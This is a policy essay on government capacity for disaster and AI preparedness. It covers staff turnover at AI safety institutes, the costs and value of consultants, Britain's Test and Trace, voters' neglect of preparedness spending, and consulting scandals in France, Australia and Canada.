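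| One year | 16 months | 9 | 56% |
| Two years | 28 months | 21 | 75% |
| Four years | 52 months | 45 | 87% |

Extending a posting from one year to two makes a big difference, but extending it to four adds less. If the agency hires each successor in time to start as soon as the predecessor leaves, a two-year posting is fully useful for 21 of its 24 months, or 88% of the time. Hiring successors on time would therefore gain about as much as doubling the posting to four years, and might be easier than persuading a researcher to stay away from industry that long.

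AISI will soon face this problem. If the 15 senior appointments on the Commission's list started about when the department reported them, they will all end between April and October 2027. The heads of testing and alignment would leave within a week of each other. Some of the 15 may have left already or moved into permanent posts, and others may win open competitions to stay. But a department that hires many people quickly on identical terms risks losing many of them at around the same time, so it should vary the length of the appointments or start looking for successors well before they end.

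Information about a particular model may be useful for only a few months, while an understanding of how a hospital regulator works, or why an earlier exercise failed, can remain useful for years. Staff turnover was one reason Britain failed to act on its pandemic exercises. A testing team can therefore use researchers on two-year terms for much of its technical work, but it also needs longer-serving staff who remember what the last group found and can make sure somebody acts on it.

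Former officials would be well suited to be the first members of a reserve. Someone who leaves AISI or CAISI after two years knows how the agency works, has often already passed vetting, and will learn about newer models in their next job. The reserve would have to keep in touch with former officials and renew their clearances before they lapsed, which costs far less than recruiting and vetting someone new. It would also have to check their new employers and shareholdings, because someone who once tested a company's models may now work for that company.

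## What consultants do for governments and whether they are worth the price

A government with too few specialists of its own and no reserve to call up usually pays a consulting firm. During the pandemic, Britain hired more than 2,000 consultants to help run its Covid-19 testing service. Such contracts have a bad reputation, but firms sell several different services as "consultancy", and some are much better value than others.

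### Four services under one name

Some consultants sell specialist knowledge. A health ministry might need someone who has set up a high-volume testing laboratory, but only for three weeks.

Other consultants work as extra staff, filling posts that an agency has not managed to fill itself. Both departments and consulting firms told the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, that consultants add less value in this role (*Lessons learned*, 2025).

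Firms also sell project management. Their staff draw up a schedule, coordinate suppliers and chase whoever is late. A ministry badly needs this help when it has to open hundreds of test sites in a few weeks.

Finally, officials sometimes hire consultants to back a decision they have already made. Andrew Sturdy, a management professor at the University of Bristol, is quoted in MiP's *Management consultants make trusts less efficient, study finds* as saying that hospital managers can use consultants to "force through existing decisions". This is a poor way to prepare for disasters. A minister who wants to save money on a stockpile can ask a firm how to close it, and will get a competent report with no assessment of whether closing it is wise.

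The British government defines consultancy as temporary advice from people outside an organization's own structure, and it classes temporary workers who fill ordinary posts as "contingent labor". But firms often combine several services in one contract. The Home Office, for example, counted a £51 million mobile communications program as consultancy even though it included other work. Partly for this reason, nobody knows how much the government spends on consultants. The National Audit Office found estimates for central government in 2022–23 ranging from £1.34 billion to £2.23 billion.

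### Why contracts are quicker than hiring

A consulting firm already employs the people it sends, so the government doesn't have to find them, persuade them to change jobs or wait for them to work out their notice. The government can also skip much of the procurement process by hiring through a framework. This is an agreement that fixes the legal terms, and often maximum prices, with a list of approved suppliers. The main British framework for management consultancy has 219 suppliers, according to GCA's *Management Consultancy Framework Four (MCF4)*. A department describes the work, invites bids from the suitable firms and picks one. In some circumstances it can choose a firm without a competition.

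Limits on staff numbers also push work toward contractors. If a minister caps a department at 500 employees, any additional worker has to come from a firm, even at a much higher price. Budget rules have a similar effect. Departments can often pay contractors from the capital budget for a new computer system, which is easier to get than money for permanent salaries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (2025).

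Salary limits also lead departments to hire consultants. A department that is not allowed to pay a specialist £90,000 a year can pay a firm £850 a day for the same skills, because the fee doesn't appear on any civil service pay scale. The total bill can go up even though the limits are meant to save money, because they control only the number of employees and what each one earns.

### When employing someone becomes cheaper

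The following comparison is for an experienced digital specialist. The salary and overheads are assumptions, the pension rate is the one AISI pays, and the tax is National Insurance, which British employers pay on top of wages.

| Yearly cost of an employee | |
|---|---|
| Salary | £60,000 |
| Employer's pension contribution (28.97%) | £17,382 |
| Employer's National Insurance (15% of pay above £5,000) | £8,250 |
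| Equipment, training and office space | £10,000 |
| Total | £95,632 |

One supplier on a government framework for digital services charges £850 a day for a consultant who can "ensure, advise", the fifth of seven grades on its *Standard Rate Card* (2026). Employing someone becomes cheaper once the agency needs more than

£95,632 ÷ £850 ≈ 113 days of work a year

An employee works about 220 days a year after holidays and sick leave, so the break-even point is roughly half a year's work. A consultant who stayed for all 220 days would cost £187,000, nearly twice as much as the employee. The answer varies with the assumptions:

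| Assumption changed | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| None | 113 days |
| Day rate of £1,100, the Test and Trace average | 87 days |
| Agency cannot reclaim 20% VAT on the fee | 94 days |
| Recruitment costs £15,000, spread over three years | 118 days |
| Employee on AISI's top package of £145,000; consultant at £1,100 a day | 180 days |

Judging by the last row, consultants compare better when the skills are scarce enough to earn a high salary. But £1,100 a day is the top rate on that supplier's rate card, and few people who have trained frontier AI models would work for that. At £2,000 a day, the break-even point would fall to 99 days.

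The calculation assumes that the agency can find an employee and has useful work for them all year. If it needs someone for only 60 days, the consultant costs £51,000, while the employee costs £95,632 and may have little to do for the other 160 days.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found an even bigger gap. In 2023, the average digital contractor in the public sector cost £182,000 a year, about three times the £61,000 cost of the average permanent employee. Contractors made up 18% of the two groups combined but accounted for 39% of the spending on them.

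That ratio probably overstates what a department would save by replacing a contractor with an employee, because it compares averages, and contractors may do more senior or technical jobs than the typical permanent employee. The review also does not break down the £61,000. If that figure covers only salary, adding a pension and National Insurance would raise it to about £87,000, and the ratio would fall to roughly two to one, close to the result above. The ratio also describes people who fill digital posts for long periods, the service for which consultants are hardest to justify.

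### Test and Trace

Britain had developed a reliable Covid-19 test by January 2020 but lacked coordinated laboratory capacity and had to stop most community testing in March, according to a summary of the Covid-19 Inquiry's latest findings in Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry*. On May 28 the government launched NHS Test and Trace to test people in England, find the contacts of those infected and tell them to isolate. Dido Harding, a former telecoms chief executive, ran it.

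The new service had almost no staff of its own. By the end of October 2020 it had signed 407 contracts worth £7 billion, according to the National Audit Office's *The government’s approach to test and trace in England* (2020). By the following March the total was 964 contracts worth £14.1 billion. Most of the money bought tests, laboratory work and call centers rather than advice. Serco and Sitel, for example, ran the national contact tracing lines as outsourcing contractors, not consultants.

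Consultants mainly worked at headquarters, where they made up 45% of staff in April 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Test and trace in England* (2021). Harding's team had used them to staff the organization quickly and in November 2020 had planned to reduce their number. Instead it rose:

| Date | Consultants | Average day rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 2,164 | |
| February 2021 | 2,586 | About £1,100 |
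| April 2021 | 2,239 | |
| January 2022 | 1,476 | £1,244 |
| May 2022 | 580 | £989 |

The peak figure and the 2022 figures come from a letter to MPs by UKHSA, the health security agency that took over the service. Trendall, in *Test and trace*, gave a slightly lower peak of 2,504 consultants, who cost £1,100 each per day, or £2.75 million in total. Deloitte received about £1 million of that, according to *Test and Trace spends £1 million per day on Deloitte consultants* (2021). The highest rate for any consultant was £6,624 a day.

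If the service had paid £2.75 million on each of 220 working days, the consultants would have cost about £605 million a year, less than 5% of the £13.5 billion that Test and Trace spent in 2020–21. Hiring fewer of them would have saved a substantial amount, but the program would still have been expensive.

#### What the auditors and MPs found

The National Audit Office reported that the test-and-trace service had grown quickly but used much of its capacity badly. In April 2021 it returned 90% of in-person test results within 24 hours, up from 38% in October and a low of 17% in December. Each week from December onward, it reached at least 84% of the contacts it knew about, above the 80% that SAGE had recommended. But its laboratories ran at 45% of capacity on average, and its tracers and call handlers spent at most 49% of their paid time working. People had registered results for only 14%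 of the 691 million rapid tests it sent out.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that examines government spending, was much harsher. In March 2021 it called the cost "staggering" and said the service could not show how far it had slowed the virus (Dunton, 2021, *MPs question return on DHSC’s ‘staggering’ £37bn NHS Test and Trace programme*). It told the service to "wean itself off" consultants (HFMA, *MPs call for test and trace improvements*). In October it added that Test and Trace had failed to keep what MPs regarded as its central promise, to prevent another lockdown.

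Harding replied that her team had built a testing system from scratch and had tested more people than comparable European countries. Daily testing capacity did rise from about 100,000 in May 2020 to 800,000 in January 2021.

The service said it still needed consultants because the civil service lacked some skills and paid too little, and because the coming move to the new agency made planning hard. The committee's figures partly support this. Computer Weekly reported that 37% of 523 recruitment campaigns failed. About 330 succeeded, so hiring was difficult but often possible. At the employee cost in the earlier example, replacing 1,000 consultants on £1,100 a day would have saved about £146 million a year.

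Neither body measured what the consultants achieved. Test and Trace could work only if people took tests and stayed at home, and only 43% of those with symptoms said they fully followed the isolation rules. Even excellent consultants could not have fixed that from headquarters. Hiring them was sensible in May 2020, when nobody else could have come in time. A fairer criticism is that the government still relied on them a year later, when most of them were doing work it knew would continue.

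#### Public reaction and other contracts

People were angrier about the consultants' day rates than about the unused laboratories. In October 2020 Sky News reported that Boston Consulting Group had been paid about £10 million for some 40 consultants over four months. When MPs published their findings the next March, the Royal College of Nursing contrasted the fees with the 1% pay rise that ministers had just proposed for most NHS staff. Meg Hillier, who chaired the committee, blamed "over-priced consultants" for part of the bill, The London Economic reported. Social media users falsely claimed that the government had spent the program's entire £37 billion two-year budget on a phone app.

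Test and Trace was the largest user of pandemic consultants but not the only one. Sturdy wrote in an article for 360info that public bodies issued £664 million of Covid-19 consulting contracts in the first financial year. He found no convincing argument that management consultants knew more about pandemics than health managers did, and thought the government had often used them as "expensive temps". The firms were available immediately partly because the pandemic had hurt their other business, and he thought this should have made them much cheaper.

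The government also wasted billions of pounds on protective equipment, which officials bought under the same pressure as when they hired consultants. In July 2026 the Covid-19 Inquiry called for a pool of officials trained in emergency procurement, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry* (2026). Some of these officials could also negotiate consultants' rates and end dates. Britain already has a small version of this pool, a team of 39 commercial specialists in the Cabinet Office who helped to get ventilators made during the pandemic.

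### Do consultants improve efficiency?

The best-known statistical evidence comes from English hospitals. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, published by Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues in 2018, followed 120 hospital trusts, the public bodies that run NHS hospitals, for four years. According to Warwick Business School, the trusts spent an average of £1.2 million a year each on consultants, ranging from nothing to £5.6 million.

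The researchers measured each trust's efficiency with an index that compares its costs with the national average for the same treatments. They estimated that trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient, by an amount equivalent to a loss of £10,600 a year at the average level of spending, RCNi reported. Some trusts improved, but they were exceptions. Consultants also had no significant effect on how patients rated their care.

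A loss of £10,600 is trivial for a hospital trust and less than 1% of the average consulting bill of £1.2 million. It matters more that the researchers found no savings, on average, to offset those fees.

The study cannot prove that consultants caused the inefficiency, because trusts were not assigned consultants at random and a badly run hospital may be more likely to hire them. The researchers tested this by comparing efficiency with consulting spending in earlier years and concluded that inefficiency had not led to the spending, according to the University of Bristol's *Management consultancy and inefficiency in the NHS*. That test helps, but it cannot rule out a lasting problem, such as a weak board or an expensive old building, that led a trust to hire consultants one year and kept its costs high the next.

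*Using management consultancy brings inefficiency to the NHS* (Policy & Politics, 2018) partly blames managers, saying they sometimes buy the wrong advice or fail to act on good advice, and calls for more research. *The management consultancy effect* (2022), by much the same team, found that hospitals' use of consultants tended to create demand for more consultancy. Neither paper is about emergencies, and a firm that fails to cut a hospital's costs might still be good at opening test sites.

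People who buy consultancy think much better of it. In a 2025 survey by the National Audit Office, 86% of officials called consultants' contribution valuable. But only 48 people answered the question, and many of them were responsible for hiring consultants, so they were partly judging their own decisions. The Ministry of Defence reported that consultants on one contract had identified £532 million in savings and that another contract had returned 70 times its cost. Those figures are impressive if the ministry makes the savings, which is harder than identifying them.

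### Does outsourcing make governments less capable?

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, and Rosie Collington argue in *The Big Con* (2023) that governments lose expertise as well as money when they hire consultants. Officials learn by doing difficult work and making mistakes. When a firm does the work, its staff learn instead, and they take that knowledge with them when the contract ends. The next time the problem comes up, the government is less able to do the job itself or to tell whether a firm is doing it well, so it hires consultants again, on worse terms.

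Ordinary staff turnover shows how quickly this could happen. In the British civil service, between 6% and 15% of digital staff leave each year. If an agency stops replacing them because a contractor now does the work, then after five years it will have between

0.94⁵ ≈ 73% and 0.85⁵ ≈ 44%

of the original team, and those who remain will be out of practice.

Test and Trace fits part of the argument. After nearly a year, consultants still made up almost half of the service's central staff. The government also doesn't collect data on how it uses consultants, so departments can't easily see which skills they keep buying. In January 2023 ministers closed the Government Consulting Hub, an in-house consultancy with 70 to 100 staff, to reduce the size of the civil service. The Hub's online library of past consulting work closed with it.

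Other evidence indicates that governments do not hire consultants only because they have lost their own managers. Sturdy points out that organizations with more managers use consultants more, and suggests that senior officials have developed a habit of calling in well-known firms. Governments can also rebuild lost skills. Britain's driver licensing agency has relied mainly on its own digital staff since 2015, and fills all its junior software engineering posts through its own training programs.

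Defenders of consultancy argue that some skills are not worth keeping in-house. If a government needs to model the failure of a particular type of dam once in 20 years, an employee hired only for that task would lose the skill between jobs. A firm that does the work for ten countries gets regular practice and may know far more than any one government could. It can also bring together a large team for three months, which is what a crisis demands.

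Both arguments can be right, because they apply to different work. Mazzucato and Collington's is strongest for tasks a government does every year, such as running its own computer systems or judging suppliers, and the defense of consultants is strongest for short, unusual jobs. But a government needs some skill of its own even to hire well for those jobs. Amanda Clarke, a Canadian expert on digital government, told Policy Options (2022) that other reforms to government technology contracts won't work without in-house staff who can plan and oversee the projects.

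A government can also share specialists among its departments, which keeps their skills in regular use even if no single ministry needs them all year. Germany's state-owned consultancy has more than 900 staff and advises public bodies on infrastructure, finance and digital projects. Sharing doesn't help when every ministry needs the same skill in the same week, so a government still needs a reserve of specialists or a contract with outside experts.

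### Contracts for rare disasters

A government preparing for a catastrophe can safely contract out work that has a clear end and that its own staff can check, such as setting up a laboratory, mapping a hospital's suppliers or rebuilding a hacked computer network. It can also safely hire a firm to look for weaknesses in its plans, because independence from officials helps with that work.

A government should itself decide what to buy and whether an AI model is safe enough to use. Consulting firms may also work for AI companies, and they have an interest in finding problems that need more consulting. Sturdy argues that firms promote people mainly for selling more work, regardless of what the client needs. Officials have conflicts of interest too, but they don't earn bonuses for prolonging an emergency.

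Better terms can reduce the cost of the contracts that remain. A government could guarantee a quick response by paying a firm a retainer, as in the earlier example of a reserve. Suppose it pays £10,000 a year to reserve the £850-a-day consultant. The contract would still be cheaper than an employee for up to

(£95,632 − £10,000) ÷ £850 ≈ 101 days a year

so the guarantee costs little. The firm must reserve named people, though, and must not promise the same ones to three governments that would all need them in a pandemic.

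The contract should also become harder to extend as the emergency goes on. Test and Trace's managers planned in November 2020 to use fewer consultants, but had more in April 2021 than in December 2020. A contract could cut the number of consultants by a quarter every three months after the first six months, unless a minister publicly approved an exception. That would push an agency to start recruiting in the first week, when it is busiest and most tempted to delay.

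France and Australia require consulting contracts to include the transfer of knowledge to officials. The National Audit Office warns that this often fails when it is left to the end, because by then everyone has moved on to the next problem. It works better if officials work alongside the consultants from the start. The government could also withhold part of the fee until its own staff have run the system without help in an exercise.

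Publishing the results would let other departments use them and let outsiders spot mistakes. The University of Bristol's *Rethinking the governance of external consultancy in the public sector* proposes that clients share firms' reports and evaluations of the firms, and that firms declare conflicts of interest. Firms will object that publication exposes their methods to competitors, and some findings about weak points in a power grid would help an attacker. A government can deal with both problems by agreeing with the firm before work starts on what it will publish, and by giving the full version to officials in other departments who have security clearance.

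The same proposals would limit repeat business, to stop a firm from making itself indispensable. A government preparing for disasters should be more careful with such limits, because the firm that built a testing network last time may be the only one that can restart it within a week, and banning it would hurt the public more than the firm. It would be safer to let that firm bid again but insist that the government own the software, data and supplier lists, so that officials or a competitor could take over.

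## Why hiring consultants is politically costly

A consulting contract can be good value and still damage the minister who approved it. Opponents can quote the firm's name, the total price and the day rate, often from the government's own records. If the consultants help prevent an outbreak or a blackout, the minister has no visible result to justify the spending.

Day rates are easy to attack because people compare them with their own pay. In 2020 the French state paid the American firm McKinsey €3,312 a day per consultant for work on the future of the teaching profession, according to *Cabinets de conseil* (2022), a summary of a French Senate inquiry. Most French employees take home less than that in a month. The comparison is unfair because the fee also covers the firm's offices, support staff and profit, but explaining this takes longer than quoting the figure.

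When a minister hires consultants, critics usually accuse the minister of running a department that can't do its own job without help, and of letting a consulting firm get rich from that weakness. Even a good result doesn't fully answer them, because they can still ask why officials could not have achieved it themselves.

### What voters reward

The best evidence that voters give little credit for preparation comes from the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with the vote for the president's party in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, over the presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. Relief meant payments after a disaster, such as compensation for lost crops, while preparedness included flood defenses, training and contingency planning. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05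 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, in 2008 prices.

Their model compares each county with itself over time and removes nationwide swings between elections. In simplified form it is

vote share = a × ln(relief per person + 1) + b × ln(preparedness per person + 1) + other factors

The logarithm (ln) means that each extra dollar counts for less than the one before. They estimated a at 0.454, so raising relief from $1 to $10 per person would gain the president's party

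0.454 × (ln 11 − ln 2) ≈ 0.77 percentage points

Relief spending gained about one vote for every $27,000 spent. The estimated effect of preparedness spending on votes was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so there was no evidence that voters rewarded preparedness.

Preparedness nevertheless saved much more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms, or about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the next term by about $49.4 million, which is $7.37 for every dollar spent. Because flood defenses last longer than one term, Healy and Malhotra also counted savings in later terms, allowing for 4% interest and 6% wear a year. This raised their estimate to about $15 for every dollar spent.

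The $15 saved per dollar is an average for fairly common disasters. If the government funds the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will save less, and a dollar spent on AI specialists may not save $15 either.

Voters' response to disaster relief depended more on who received the money than on when it was spent. Relief in the year before an election had about the same effect as relief over three years, so short memories were not the whole explanation. Voters rewarded payments to individuals, such as farmers, but not relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending helps whole communities.

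Hiring consultants has the same political weakness as building a flood wall, because the benefit is shared, and it also sends money to a private firm. Healy and Malhotra found that voters don't reward preparedness, but not that they punish it. They didn't study consultants, so their data don't show whether voters would object more to a consultant's work than to an official's. They also studied presidents, whereas a minister or agency head may worry more about a hostile hearing than about the next election.

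A made-up example shows how a minister might reason. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a certain disaster before the next election and a 20% chance that a consulting contract becomes a damaging news story. Let C be the political benefit of being prepared if the disaster comes, including the blame avoided, and L the loss from the story. The contract helps the minister only if

0.02 × C > 0.20 × L, or C > 10 × L

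The contract may be a much better deal for the public. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening and a £2 million contract would cut the damage by £500 million, the contract's expected benefit is £10 million.

Ministers might hire consultants anyway, out of duty or because leaving the country unprepared could end their careers, though the blame often comes too late to affect them. Britain's Covid-19 Inquiry published its criticism of pandemic planning before 2020 in July 2024, two weeks after the party that had governed since 2010 lost power.

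Voters do support preparation when they can see the danger. In 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood defenses, although many of them lived far from the levees it would repair. Healy and Malhotra also mention the airport security introduced after the September 11 attacks, which every passenger notices. Voters' interest can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% called hurricane protection their top concern, though the question was slightly different.

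### France: McKinsey and the presidential election

French ministries spent €379 million on consultants in 2018 and €893 million in 2021, according to the medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. Only about half of the 2021 total paid for work with a strong strategic element, and most of the rest was for computer systems. The Sénat (2022) put the total, including public agencies, at more than €1 billion when it presented a bill to limit the use of consultants.

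Some of the work was for the pandemic. McKinsey helped the health ministry with vaccination projections, polling on reluctance to be vaccinated, and information about stocks. When senators questioned the health minister, Olivier Véran, in February 2022, he compared the pandemic to a war and said the firms had reinforced overstretched teams, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Éliane Assassi, the Communist senator who wrote the inquiry's report, asked him whether one assignment hadn't been a bit expensive.

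The Sénat's report *Un phénomène tentaculaire* came out in March 2022, less than a month before the first round of the presidential election. Its most damaging finding was about tax rather than the quality of the advice. Senators found that McKinsey's French companies had paid no corporate tax for about ten years, although one of the firm's partners had told them under oath that it paid tax in France. They asked a prosecutor to look into possible false testimony. McKinsey said it had followed French tax law. A multinational can often reduce its taxable profit legally by paying fees to its own companies abroad, so paying no corporate tax does not prove fraud.

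Days before the first round of the presidential election, two of President Emmanuel Macron's ministers held a press conference to defend the government's consulting contracts. One of them, Amélie de Montchalin, insisted that "we have nothing to hide", according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. Macron still won the runoff with 58.5% of the vote. The affair took up ministers' time, but there is no good evidence that it changed the result.

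The French government had already told ministries in January 2022 to spend less on consultants. The Sénat called that instruction late and incomplete. It passed its own bill in October with no votes against, and the bill was then pending in the lower house for almost 14 months, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale. One member of that committee complained that the state had taken part in its own disarmament.

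The dependence on consultants probably began with an earlier attempt to save money. The think tank SKEMA Publika (2024) traced it to a government spending review that began in 2007 and cut many civil service posts. Later governments took the blame for hiring firms to do some of the work. In January 2024, the lower house received a report on the bill to regulate consulting firms' role in public policy (Millienne and Sansu, 2024).

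### Australia: leaked tax plans and a faulty report

#### PwC

From 2013, the Australian Treasury consulted Peter Collins, a tax partner at the accounting and consulting firm PwC, on new laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. Collins signed confidentiality agreements but shared what he learned with colleagues in Australia and overseas, who used it to sell companies ways around the laws before they took effect. According to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023), this put A$180 million a year in tax at risk and earned PwC at least A$2.5 million from the first group of clients.

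The tax office found signs of the leak in late 2017, but secrecy rules stopped it from giving the Treasury the details. In February 2018 the Treasury had Collins sign another confidentiality agreement. The regulator of tax advisers eventually canceled his registration, barred him from reapplying for two years and ordered PwC to manage conflicts of interest better. Those sanctions became widely known only in January 2023. In March PwC's chief executive, Tom Seymour, called the scandal a "perception issue". Senators published 144 pages of internal PwC emails on May 2, and Seymour stepped down six days later. The Treasury then referred the case to the police.

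The Treasury had asked Collins to comment on draft laws and was not buying a report from PwC, so a ban on consulting contracts would not have prevented the leak. A government that shows draft AI rules to specialists from AI companies takes a similar risk, even if it doesn't pay them.

PwC suffered most of the consequences. The Australian Greens wanted to bar it from bidding for public work until all the investigations ended. The firm sold its government consulting business to a private equity company for one Australian dollar, and many of that business's staff kept advising the government under a new name, Scyne Advisory.

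#### The first audit of external labor

The scandal broke under a Labor government, which had won power in 2022 after promising to rely less on outside workers. In May 2023 the finance minister, Katy Gallagher, released an audit showing that in its last year the previous conservative government had used the equivalent of 53,900 full-time outside workers on top of 144,300 public servants (Gallagher 2023). She called them a "shadow workforce". Outsourced services, which included cleaning and security, accounted for 68.9% of the external labor. The audit was fair criticism of a government that had capped staff numbers and then bought labor elsewhere, but voters who connected the figure with PwC would have been wrong about who most of these workers were.

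#### Deloitte

In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired Deloitte for about A$440,000 to review the partly automated system that penalizes welfare recipients who miss appointments or fail to meet other obligations. After Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed references that looked invented. Paoli (2025) reported that the errors included nonexistent research papers and a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte had used generative AI for part of the work.

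Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, according to CFO Dive, or about 22% of the contract's value. In a letter to the department, its chief executive in Australia, Joanne Gorton, apologized and admitted that the firm had not followed its own review processes (Deloitte, 2025). In *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, the Australian Greens called for the power to ban unethical suppliers from federal work for up to five years. The party also argued that, despite the errors, the substance of the report confirmed serious doubts about whether the penalty system was lawful.

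Labor had promised to rely less on consultants and now had to explain why it had paid for this report. The department had also accepted the report without noticing the errors. An official who knew the case law might have spotted the false quotation, and anyone could have searched for the missing papers. AI tools make such checks more important because a firm can use them to produce a convincing list of references without reading any of them.

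A third firm, KPMG, got into trouble in 2026, when its chairman in Australia admitted that staff had passed confidential information about one telecoms company to colleagues bidding for work with its rival, according to Claims Journal's *PMG Australia Scandal Widens After It Confirms Optus Data Was Also Misused* (2026). The clients were companies, not the government, but senators immediately compared the case with PwC's. KPMG had supposedly kept the two teams apart with an internal barrier, the safeguard firms usually offer governments worried about conflicts of interest.

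### Canada: rules that officials did not follow

Canadian public bodies awarded McKinsey 97 contracts worth C$209 million between 2011 and early 2023, for benchmarking, management advice and computer systems. Parliament asked the auditor general, Karen Hogan, to investigate. Her June 2024 report, *Professional Services Contracts*, found "frequent disregard" for procurement rules. Officials awarded about 70% of the contracts without competition. In four of the 28 competitions they held, they appeared to have designed the process to suit McKinsey.

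Small contracts sometimes led to much larger spending. In 2020 the employment department gave McKinsey a C$35,000 contract without competition, followed by three more, and the four contracts totalled C$5.8 million. Hogan's team examined 33 contracts in detail and found that officials could not show value for money in 19 of them. Sometimes nobody had recorded why the work was needed or whether all of it had been delivered.

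The security findings matter most for preparedness. In 13 of the 17 contracts with security requirements, departments could not show that every consultant had the right clearance. A government might reasonably hire a firm to find weak points in its power grid, but it needs to know who will have access to the results.

McKinsey was an easy target for the opposition Conservatives. According to Consulting.ca's *Auditor general says feds didn’t follow rules on awarding McKinsey contracts* (2024), public bodies spent roughly C$200 million on the firm, only C$8.6 million of it under the last Conservative government, and annual spending rose above C$55 million under Justin Trudeau's Liberals. But state-owned companies, such as the post office and a pipeline operator, awarded 55% of the contracts by value, and ministers do not normally choose those companies' suppliers.

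According to The Logic, McKinsey replied that it had received just 0.27% of what the government spent on this kind of work over the 12 years, and that Hogan had not suggested it did anything wrong in seeking contracts. That small share shows how much a famous name matters in politics, since hundreds of other firms received the rest of the money but Parliament asked for an audit only of McKinsey.

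Hogan's only new recommendation was that public bodies actively check procurement officials for conflicts of interest and keep the results on file. Earlier reviews had recommended ways to fix the other problems. The procurement minister said the government had followed earlier advice and created a senior post to oversee how officials document and monitor contracts.

The same government had already faced embarrassment over ArriveCAN, an app it bought during the pandemic to collect travelers' health information at the border. In February 2024 Hogan reported that the records were so poor that she could only estimate the app's cost, at C$59.5 million.

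### Misconduct and high prices are different problems

News reports often mix up misconduct by firms, mistakes by officials and fees that people simply find too high.

| Case | Established | Suspicion or matter of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey in France | Spending on consultants more than doubled; the firm paid no corporate tax for years | Whether it broke tax law or lied under oath; whether its fees were too high |
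| PwC in Australia | A partner broke confidentiality agreements, and colleagues profited from the secrets | How many of the 63 people who received the emails knew they were confidential |
| Deloitte in Australia | A paid report contained invented sources | Whether its main conclusions were wrong |
| McKinsey in Canada | Officials broke purchasing rules and often could not show value for money | Whether the firm's work was poor |

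The PwC case is the only one of these in which investigators proved that people at a firm deliberately betrayed a government. Deloitte was careless, Canadian officials were mainly responsible for the failures there, and much of the French anger was about what consultants charged and who should run the state.

These problems also need different remedies. A lower day rate would not have stopped Collins, and a stricter confidentiality agreement would not have helped a Canadian department that never recorded why it needed McKinsey. Cutting all spending on consultants by the same percentage penalises a firm that sets up a good testing laboratory as much as one that steals secrets.

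### What happened to the promised cuts

Australia has published the most detailed results. The Australian Department of Finance's *Report on the 2023-24 Audit of Employment* (2025) counted A$5.97 billion of spending on external labor in that year:

| Type of worker | Spending | Full-time equivalent | Cost per full-time year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | A$3,961 million | 12,700 | A$312,000 |
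| Labor hire | A$1,475 million | 7,840 | A$188,000 |
| Consultants | A$536 million | 1,430 | A$375,000 |

Consultants were the most expensive workers but accounted for only 9% of spending. The department defines them as people who give independent advice, whereas contractors do specialized work under an agency's direction.

Australia's Labor government says it saved A$5.3 billion during its first term, which ended in 2025, and converted 11,800 outside roles into public service jobs. It has promised to save another A$6.4 billion. Both figures include costs other than wages, so they do not show how much less the government spends on consultants. If the new savings are spread over four years, ending every consultancy contract would save only about A$2.1 billion, a third of the target. Most of the rest will have to come from using fewer contractors and agency workers, who mainly build computer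 systems and manage projects.

Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to stop non-essential consultancy and then halve consultancy spending, saving £550 million in the first year and £680 million in the second. Since November 2024, a minister has had to approve any consultancy contract worth more than £600,000 or lasting over nine months. Outsiders will struggle to check the savings, because the National Audit Office's estimates of consultancy spending in 2022–23 differed by £890 million, more than the government promised to save in either year.

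As a side effect, the approval rule also gives opponents the name of a minister who personally agreed to the contract, so ministers have a reason to refuse even good contracts.

In its 2023 budget, Canada's government promised to cut planned discretionary spending on consultants, other professional services and travel by about 15%. The auditor general's figures end in the 2022–23 financial year, just before the cut began. Departments spent C$8.3 billion that year on the types of service that McKinsey provided, about 70% more than in 2011–12.

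The United States moved much faster. In February 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to justify their contracts with ten large consulting firms, which were due to receive more than $65 billion in fees in 2025 and later years. Agencies canceled many contracts, and in May Booz Allen Hamilton, one of the ten, announced it would cut about 2,500 jobs. In January 2026 the Treasury canceled 31 more contracts with the firm because one of its employees had leaked tax returns, including President Trump's. Announcements of canceled contracts often exaggerate the savings by quoting a contract's maximum value, which the agency might never have spent.

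#### Moved, relabeled or stopped

In Australia, a lot of work moved in-house. The 11,800 conversions equal more than half the number of outside workers counted in 2023–24 (21,970), although some happened before that year and others afterward. Many of those employees presumably do the same jobs as before and will still be there when the next problem comes up.

Relabeling is harder to detect. An agency can turn a consultant into a contractor by directing the work itself, and its consultancy spending will fall even if the same person keeps doing the same work. Changes in what auditors count can also make spending appear to fall. Australia's first audit found about A$20.8 billion of spending on external labor, but that total included outsourced services, which the second audit left out. The Australian Department of Finance warns that the two totals are not directly comparable, so a politician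 who claimed that spending had fallen by 71% would be misleading the public.

The American cuts probably stopped more work, because the administration was dismissing its own staff and closing 18F at about the same time. An agency that lost both its contractor and the official who managed the contract is unlikely to have taken over the work itself, though some of the canceled work may have been wasteful.

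#### In-house consulting units

Several governments have tried to replace firms with in-house consultants. In February 2022, during the inquiry, the French minister Gabriel Attal announced plans for an internal state consultancy (Sénat, 2022), which the government later set up. Australian Government Consulting began work in 2023 with about A$11 million for its first two years. That is around A$5.5 million a year, or 1% of what the government spent on outside consultants in 2023–24.

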